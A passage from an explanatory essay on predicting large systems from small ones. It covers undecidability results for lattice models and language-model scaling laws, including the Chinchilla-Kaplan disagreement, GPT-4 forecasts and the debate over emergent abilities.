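The change can be predicted from the tiles, by multiplying 3, 4 and 7 to get 84, but not from the behaviour of smaller lattices. Extrapolation fails because the rules include a long count that has no effect until it is complete.

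### What undecidability adds

Knowing a system's rules is sometimes not enough to predict its behaviour either. A type of question is undecidable if no step-by-step procedure can give the correct answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Running the program doesn't always answer this, because a program that has not stopped after a billion steps might stop at the next one.

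Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. A simplified version of the argument starts by supposing that a checking program always gives the right answer. A second program could then run the checker on its own code and do the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist. The proof rules out only a method that works for all programs, and many individual programs are still easy to check.

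*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) extends this result to a simple model of a magnet, a lattice of spins that are each either 0 or 1 and interact only with their immediate neighbours. The interactions can be chosen so that the ground state contains the full history of a computation, such as a run of the Game of Life, with each layer of the lattice representing one step. The paper then adds "magnifier" blocks that become all 0s or all 1s depending on whether a cell is dead or alive. This makes the lattice's overall magnetisation (the share of spins in state 1) depend on the result of the computation.

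No general method can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions, because such a method could also answer undecidable questions about programs. Gu and colleagues presented this result as a stronger form of Anderson's argument that knowing the laws for the parts does not let us reconstruct the whole.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result about whether a lattice system is gapped or gapless, a question that physicists ask in practice. As the lattice grows without limit, a gapped system's spectral gap stays above some fixed value, while a gapless system's possible energies merge into a continuous range just above the ground state.

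Cubitt and colleagues designed a family of lattices, each representing one input to a computer program. A lattice is gapped if the program eventually stops on that input and gapless otherwise. Its ground state contains a pattern of squares with sides of 4, 16, 64 and so on. Each square holds a record of the same program running for as long as the space allows. If the program takes a million steps to stop, only squares with room for that many include the ending. Each of these squares adds a little energy, and once the lattice contains enough of them, a gap suddenly appears. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) summarises the central step as a relation between the size at which the energy changes and the program's running time.

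Below that size, a lattice whose program will stop looks gapless, just like one whose program will run for ever. No general procedure can calculate whether the change will occur, or at what size. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that any method of extrapolating from finite sizes "must fail in general". They also proved that, for some individual lattices, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to determine whether a gap exists. Therefore, unlike in the 84-tile example, studying the rules is not guaranteed to show how a larger lattice will behave.

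### The limits of the proofs

Undecidability in these models depends on an infinite lattice. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that most scientists think any finite system is computable, but argued that physicists need infinite models to understand real materials. Phase transitions, for example, are strictly defined only for infinite systems. Their argument fairly defends the result's importance to physics, but it doesn't make a finite machine undecidable.

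A finite calculation can still be too long to carry out. Gu and Perales (2012), in *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices*, showed in a new way that finding the ground state of a finite lattice of this general type is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson (2025), in *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems*, studied the problem of determining whether a measurable property of a finite quantum system will settle at a given value. They showed that it is so hard that even a quantum computer is not expected to solve it efficiently in general. Both results concern the hardest cases, and a particular system may be much easier.

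Cubitt and colleagues also called their model "highly artificial", because each particle needs an enormous number of possible states. They did not know whether undecidability would survive small changes to the interactions. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) examines this for a later version of the result, in which the particles form a single line. A finite calculation can determine the gap after a suitable small perturbation. Real materials always have imperfections, so this weakens the case that undecidability matters in practice, at least in one dimension.

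For some properties, a test at one size can determine the result for every larger size. A system is frustration-free if its ground state satisfies every local rule, like a puzzle with no mismatched tiles. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) shows that, for a given number of states per particle, there is a finite size at which passing the test guarantees that all larger systems will pass. However, the existence of such a size does not establish whether a particular test has reached it.

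These results rule out a universal method of prediction, but engineers can still predict particular systems if they have some reason, beyond a run of successful smaller tests, to think that the larger system will behave the same way. The results do not prove that any particular bridge, computer network or AI model is unpredictable, and a sudden rise in a language model's scores is not evidence of undecidability.

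## Language models: predicting training loss from smaller models

Developers of language models routinely use small models to predict how a much larger one will perform, and their predictions of training loss have been good. They use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute. Developers can usually train the largest models only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues explain in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), so they need a scaling law to choose the model's size and the amount of data before they start.

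### The formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If that probability were always one half, the loss would be 0.69. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

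Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most common form of the law:

*L*(*p*, *d*) = *ε* + *ζ*/*p*^*ι* + *η*/*d*^*κ*

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five values by training many models and adjusting the formula until it matches their losses. The three terms are:

- *ε*, the irreducible loss. Even an ideal predictor would make this much error, because text is never fully predictable.
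- *ζ*/*p*^*ι*, the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- *η*/*d*^*κ*, the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again:

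*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*p*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*d*^0.3658

With these values, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the second term by slightly more than half, and a tenfold increase in data does the same to the third. The table shows the formula's results for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Extra loss from limited parameters | Extra loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
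|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8 billion | 0.491 | 0.497 | 2.81 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because its model has more than four times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula and was trained on almost three times as much data. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 1.97 to about 14 per cent.

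### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, with compute as its only input, to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The prediction closely matched GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

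OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of the compute. The law covered the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed:

average of −log(pass rate) = *α* × compute^(−*k*)

Suppose, for example, that ten times as much compute halves −log(pass rate) for one problem. A pass rate of 1 per cent would then rise to 10 per cent, and further tenfold increases in compute would take it to 32, 56 and 75 per cent. The pass rate climbs quickly in the middle even though the law is smooth.

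OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, whose results OpenAI published as a graph, and almost as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method also requires small models to solve a problem at least occasionally, because nobody can reliably measure a pass rate close to zero.

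OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the result. But it did not say how large the prediction errors were or disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, which makes the predictions hard for outsiders to check. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

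Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a law of nearly the same form to pass rates and allows for the number of attempts at each problem. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any used in the fit. Their error averaged 2 percentage points and was largest, at 5.6 points, on a test of school mathematics. Even so, laws for individual tasks have been much less reliable than laws for loss.

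### Contradictory advice about size and data

A scaling law can also guide how developers spend a fixed budget. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is about 6*pd*, and doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Under the formula above, the lowest loss for a given amount of compute *c* comes from a number of parameters proportional to:

*c*^(*κ*/(*ι* + *κ*))

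If the exponents *ι* and *κ* are equal, this is the square root of compute, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that loss fell smoothly over many orders of magnitude. They concluded that, as compute *c* increases, the best number of parameters grows as *c*^0.73 and the amount of data only as *c*^0.27. With 1,000 times the compute, that means about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5, which means about 32 times as much of each.

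Developers had mostly followed the earlier advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 62 tasks they used from another benchmark, BIG-bench.

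The refitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so a small difference in loss can accompany a clear difference in performance. Chinchilla also used an improved training method, which may explain part of the difference in performance. Hoffmann and colleagues could afford only this one large-scale test, but the result supported their advice, and developers began training smaller models on more data.

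Kaplan and colleagues were right that larger models would have lower loss, but they were wrong about how to divide the compute. Pearce and Song (2024) say in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that this mistake led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently.

### What caused the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had trained all their models with one schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. This made short training runs look less effective than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models had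 fewer than 100 million parameters.

Pearce and Song found that most of the discrepancy came from how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters. A language model contains a table, the embedding, that converts each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of the count because the trend then looked cleaner. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in a very small one the embedding contains most of the parameters. The table below uses Pearce and Song's formula for the relationship:

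| Parameters outside the embedding | Parameters in the embedding | Embedding's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 5% |

To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's law to generate artificial results for models of the sizes that Kaplan had studied. When they left the embedding parameters out of the count, the exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five real models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference, which counts against Hoffmann's explanation, at least for models this small.

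Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law by copying several features of the original set-up. They left the model's last layer out of the parameter count and used the same 1.57-billion-token warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate gradually rises. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only a billion tokens, so its training would end before the warm-up did.

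These explanations differ in emphasis, but they all involve choices that distort small models' results more than large models' results. Watt's model steam engine was a poor guide to the full-sized one for a similar reason.

### Small models are harder to tune

Researchers who surveyed the field in 2025 concluded that scaling laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that such laws can be accurate if researchers tune the models thoroughly enough.

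Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. They include the learning rate and the number of texts that the model processes in each step. Lourie and colleagues picked combinations of settings at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. They trained more than 800 combinations at each of four sizes, about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and fitted the law to the best results. They used models with 67 and 134 million parameters to check their choices along the way, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. The final test models have about eight times as many parameters as the largest in the fit and, with data growing in proportion, need about 64 times the compute.

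They then repeated the fit with fewer combinations per size. With 4, no law was visible. With 16, there were still too many badly tuned models to fit a law reliably. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Part of the reason is that good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit for the same error) of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million parameters. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 72 per cent chance of missing this range with the smaller model and a 27 per cent chance with the larger one.

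Poor tuning of the small models can make the trend look too steep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum is really 1.0 for a small model, 0.8 for one twice as large and 0.64 for one twice as large again. If the researchers tune the smallest model badly and measure 1.2, they will see a fall of a third to the second model. Extending that trend gives 0.53 for the third model instead of 0.64. The third model would then seem to fall short, although nothing about it is new in kind.

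Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many hyperparameters effectively matter near the best settings. The number fell towards one as models grew, so tuning a large model becomes closer to tuning a single hyperparameter. More training data also made models less sensitive to their settings, especially when the number of parameters grew too. The researchers tried many ways to model how the best settings change with size, but none worked consistently.

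Other choices affected the law's accuracy, but the law was still visible. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98 per cent, and tuning separately for each amount of data halved it. Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters, and all of them gave a reasonable law. This does not necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, because the two studies measured different things. Formulas that count parameters differently can all predict loss well and still imply different ways to divide the compute.

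Thorough tuning is practical at this scale because a model with 4 million parameters trains in less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Researchers could train 65,536 of these models with the computation needed to train one model with a billion parameters.

### Small errors grow on extrapolation

Even well-tuned small models give limited information about very large ones. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The laws gave similar predictions near the data but increasingly different ones for larger models. The main uncertainty was in *ε*, the irreducible loss. In small models the other two terms are large, so different combinations of values can fit the data almost equally well. In very large models those terms shrink, and *ε* makes up nearly all of the prediction.

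The published values for Hoffmann's law show the same effect. With 20 tokens per parameter, the original and refitted versions predict:

| Parameters | Original values | Refitted values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10 trillion | 1.74 | 1.84 |

The original values were wrong because the program that fitted them averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed this. The published paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, since achieving it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

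The original values imply that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used. They had chosen that ratio using two other methods that did not depend on the faulty fit. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* warns that many results based on the original values, including some of Epoch AI's own, may need revision.

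### Choosing a design from small models

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. The original 2017 design placed these layers after each main processing step, which made training delicate. A year later, other researchers moved them before each step. A 2019 study found that the newer arrangement worked better in most settings but not all, and theoretical work in 2020 largely settled the question in its favour.

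Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. By their figures, all the runs together used about as much compute as four or five runs with a billion parameters. The older design was harder to tune at every size and became only slightly less sensitive to its settings as it grew. The newer design also had lower loss over the range they tested.

Extrapolation beyond the data was less certain. When the researchers fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the older design appeared to overtake the newer one at some larger size. When they assumed both had the same irreducible loss, the newer design stayed ahead. They preferred the newer design because they trusted the results near the data more than a distant crossing point, and because a theoretically better design still performs worse if nobody can tune it well.

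The researchers already knew which design the field had adopted, so this was an easier test than choosing between two untried ones. They also kept the training data the same. Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, so a developer can compare designs by loss alone. If the data changes, a lower loss may not mean that a model will be better at the tasks its developers care about.

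## Abilities that appear only in larger language models

Developers cannot tell from a forecast of a model's loss which tasks the model will be able to do. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, but in 2020 the model turned out to do many other tasks if the user put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. To translate a word into French, for instance, a user could list three English words with their translations, add the new word and let the model complete the list. Researchers call this few-shot learning, although the model's parameters don't change.

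Researchers had put tasks in prompts before GPT-3, but GPT-3 made the method popular. With this method, researchers could test one model on hundreds of tasks without retraining it. On some of these tasks, small models did no better than guessing, while large ones did much better.

### The early examples

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near the level of random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of cases from published results, including these:

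| Task | Model family | Parameters at which the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam-style questions (MMLU, 30 subjects) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Exam-style questions (MMLU, 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam-style questions (MMLU, 26 subjects) | Gopher | 280 billion |
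| Comparing the meanings of a word in different contexts | PaLM | 540 billion |

These models are now long out of date, and the sizes at which their abilities appeared were never precise. Each model family came in only a few sizes, so an ability first seen at 175 billion parameters may have needed far fewer. Wei and colleagues also warned that a model trained on better data might acquire the same ability at a smaller size.

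The test in the last row of the table led to a failed prediction. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed a different type of model of about the same size. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, improved markedly on the test between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so greater size was enough.

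Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This leaves open whether another method could predict them. If the smaller models all score near zero, their scores have no trend to extrapolate, but some other measurement of the same models might have one.

### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Many tests use exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is then *q*¹⁰:

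| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55. If accuracy per token improves steadily, the ability will therefore seem to appear suddenly. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that when Schaeffer and colleagues used metrics that measured how much of an answer was right, performance on addition improved gradually with model size.

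Published scores for three-digit addition allow a rough check. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and the model got each right independently, its accuracy per digit would be the cube root of its score:

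| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

From 6 to 13 billion parameters, the score rises by about 6 points for each doubling in size, and from 13 to 175 billion it rises by about 19. The implied accuracy per digit rises by 19 points per doubling over the first range and 13 over the second, so the score's acceleration does not reflect faster improvement on individual digits. The calculation treats digits as independent, although carrying links them, but it shows how large a jump the metric can produce.

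Wei and colleagues had already examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which models had seemed to improve suddenly. They found that the loss on the correct answers fell as the models grew, even among small models whose scores were close to random.

### What the metric does not explain

Critics of the objection point out that users usually need the whole answer to be right. A bank balance with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so the jump is real for the user even though its cause is gradual. Similarly, each walker on the Millennium Bridge reduced the damping by about the same amount, yet the sway began abruptly. A system can have a threshold even when one of its underlying quantities changes smoothly.

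Wei and colleagues also argued that the lack of partial credit cannot be the full explanation, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks. This argument is weaker than it looks, because multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing. If the model's probability for the right option rises from 24 to 26 per cent while the most likely wrong option stays at 25, the answer changes from wrong to right. Experiments in which the results stay divided under a smooth metric, such as those on random seeds described below, provide better evidence.

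The objection also leaves the problem of forecasting largely unsolved. Suppose two small models have per-token accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6, and each answers 500 questions with ten-token answers. On average, the first will get 0.5 answers exactly right and the second will get three, which is too few to extrapolate from reliably. Accuracy per token would give a forecaster a usable trend, but the forecaster would still have to extend it precisely. If the forecast for a larger model is 0.95 and the true figure is 0.90, the predicted exact-match score is 60 per cent and the actual score is 35 per cent.

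Wei and colleagues said their own smooth loss curves did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer says the mirage exists only because of the "choice of metric". His group's argument shows that a sudden rise in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model, but not that someone with only the small models could have forecast the rise.

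### Comparing models by loss instead of size

In 2024, Du and colleagues proposed that some jumps in ability are real and depend on training loss. On this view, a model does no better than chance at a task until its loss falls below a certain threshold, and size matters only because larger models usually have lower loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite supporting evidence from Du's group and two others, who found that models with the same loss tended to do equally well on tasks even if they had different numbers of parameters or training tokens.

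For example, the refitted scaling law from the previous section predicts a loss of 2.13 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, and the same loss for a model half that size trained on about 500 billion tokens. If an ability appeared at that loss, a graph against parameters would show a threshold at 10 billion for models trained on the smaller dataset and at 5 billion for models trained on the larger one, while a graph against loss would show the same threshold for both.

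Chinchilla and Gopher differ in size but have similar losses by this formula, and they fit the pattern reasonably well. Each was the first in its family to do well on exam questions.

Lourie and colleagues report that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or the way they divide text into tokens.

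The training data has to be the same partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to choose a common sample of text, called validation data. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, the two groups followed the same trend when the validation data came from C4. When the validation data was computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better than expected from their loss. On another test, with questions in a conversation, changing the validation data reversed which collection seemed better.

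Once some model has crossed the loss threshold for an ability, developers can measure the threshold on that model and use a scaling law to estimate when other models trained on the same data will reach it. But if no model has yet acquired the ability, developers cannot locate the threshold just from knowing that models with equal loss have equal ability.

### Chance differences between training runs

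Most studies of scaling train one model at each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common score jumped.

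The following example uses invented numbers. Successful models score 90 per cent and unsuccessful ones score 5.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A researcher who trained one model at each size would see a jump at the first size where a model happened to succeed. With bad luck, the score might rise to 90 per cent and drop back to 5 per cent at the next size. The average score over many runs at each size changes much more smoothly.

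Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold in the addition experiment. Only models with at least three layers, the successive stages in which a network processes its input, achieved high scores. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so someone who trained a single model at each size would probably overestimate it.

The results still formed two clusters when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token in the answer. Exact-match scoring therefore did not cause the clusters, which is direct evidence against the claim that smoother metrics always remove the jump.

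Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers used a cheaper substitute. They took a finished model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and replaced its final attention layer and its output layer with random values. They then trained 80 versions of it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. The results depended on the share of MMLU questions:

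- With 5 per cent, most versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required multiple-choice format.
- With 10 per cent, one cluster stayed close to zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing.
- With more than 20 per cent, all 80 versions scored around 25 per cent or higher.

A model three times as large reached that level in every run with only 10 per cent. Much of the ability that appeared suddenly was answering in the right format, a less impressive skill than knowing 57 subjects. The loss on the training text, however, varied smoothly between runs and formed a single cluster. Developers can therefore forecast that loss well but still be unable to predict whether a particular run will acquire a particular ability.

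Neural networks can be extremely sensitive to the starting values of their parameters. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing one of these values by about one ten-billionth can affect the result as much as replacing all of them with new random values.

Zhao and colleagues worked with small or partly retrained models, so they haven't shown that chance explains the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM. If chance does play a part, developers who can train a model only once can at best forecast its probability of success.

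### Making the task easier for small models

If a small model scores zero on a task, one way to get a higher score is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on examples of that task. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on a task can make the ability appear in smaller models. This suggests that some small models have the capacity for a task but saw too few examples of it in their original training. The smallest model size that succeeds after fine-tuning could then serve as an early sign of what larger models will do without fine-tuning.

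The Chemical Safety Board used a similar idea when it limited the heat loss from its small samples of T2's recipe.

Hints can also make the task easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of hint, each of which they could make stronger or weaker. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, showed it the solution with some words hidden, or combined its choice of each token with that of a stronger model.

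Researchers tested hints on Delphi, a series of models with between 447 million and 25 billion parameters. Without hints, models trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations scored close to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers showed the models a solution with half the words hidden, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent.

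Scores rose smoothly with both the strength of the hint and the size of the model. In the simplest version of their formula:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃

Here *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the strength of the hint, and researchers fit the three *β* values to the results. A stronger hint and more compute both raise *z*, so one can substitute for the other. For example, if a hint of strength 0.5 helps as much as 100 times the compute, a model trained with 10²⁰ operations and given that hint should score the same as an unaided model trained with 10²². The researchers then set *H* to zero in the fitted formula to predict how a larger model will do without a hint.

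The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ operations, scored 25.9 per cent on GSM8K. A hinted law predicted this score to within 3 points when fitted only to models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. A standard law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models with up to a tenth of the compute reduced the error by only one point. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

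These results are strong evidence against the claim that near-zero scores make prediction impossible. But van Adrichem and colleagues chose their formula after examining scores from models of all sizes, so the test was easier than forecasting before the large model existed. The method also requires a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the help, and it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

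### How often do test scores follow a predictable trend?

After training a model, researchers test it on downstream tasks, such as arithmetic or coding. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 downstream tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see how many were predictable. They counted a task as predictable if its score followed roughly a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss.

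Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) met this standard. On the other 28, models got worse as their loss fell, improved and then got worse (or the reverse), showed no trend, gave very noisy results, or improved suddenly.

The same task could also produce different trends in different studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with another group's on ten tasks that both had used. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gadre's models showed an irregular trend, while the other group's showed a clean one. Gadre and colleagues had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences in setup. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

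In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues challenged the view that downstream scores can't be predicted reliably. Earlier methods often predicted loss from compute and then the score from loss, so errors in the first step carried over into the second. They instead predicted the score directly from compute, fitting a separate law for each benchmark in the same form OpenAI had used for GPT-4's coding results.

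For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first adjusted the scores so that random guessing would score zero. On a test with four options, for example, a score of 40 per cent becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. Their average error of 2 percentage points can make the method look more accurate than it is when scores are low. On one coding test, the error was 1.5 points, but this was 13 per cent of the score.

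Several differences between the two studies help to explain their conclusions:

- **The shape of the trend.** Krajewski's formula allows an S-shaped curve, in which scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for a straight line, and they counted a curve of this kind as a breakthrough instead of a predictable trend.
- **The models.** Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models for the purpose and kept the ratio of data to parameters fixed in the main test. Lourie, Hu and Cho used results from models that other groups had trained on several collections of text.
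- **The tasks.** The 12 benchmarks in the later study were popular ones, while the 46 tasks in the earlier one covered a wider range.
- **Scores near random.** Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above random guessing, because lower scores were too noisy.

The last difference matters most for emergent abilities, because by leaving out scores near random, Krajewski and colleagues excluded the case that Wei and colleagues had described. Their method can predict how fast a score will rise once it has started rising, but not when a model that cannot do a task at all will start to succeed. They also extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute, whereas the hinted forecast for Delphi covered a factor of 1,000.

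The two findings are therefore compatible. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that downstream scores often follow simple laws under controlled conditions but frequently fail to in realistic ones. The 39 per cent figure applies to one collection of tasks and one definition of "predictable", so it is not a general success rate. Lourie, Hu and Cho thought that better methods of measurement might overcome some of the difficulties.

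### Does anything change inside the model?

Some complexity scientists, who study systems with many interacting parts, think the debate about sudden scores has little to do with emergence. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a property is emergent when the parts of a system become organised in a way that allows a new and simpler description of the whole, whether or not the change is sudden. For example, water contains too many molecules for anyone to track, but engineers can predict its flow from a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass.

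Krakauer and colleagues would use the word "emergence" for language models only when a model performs a task well and has also formed new, simplified internal representations. A model that has memorised the answer to every three-digit sum and one that has developed a general procedure for carrying digits would both score 100 per cent on three-digit addition, but only the second would meet this standard. The second would also be much more likely to cope with four-digit sums, so the difference matters for predicting what a model will do next.

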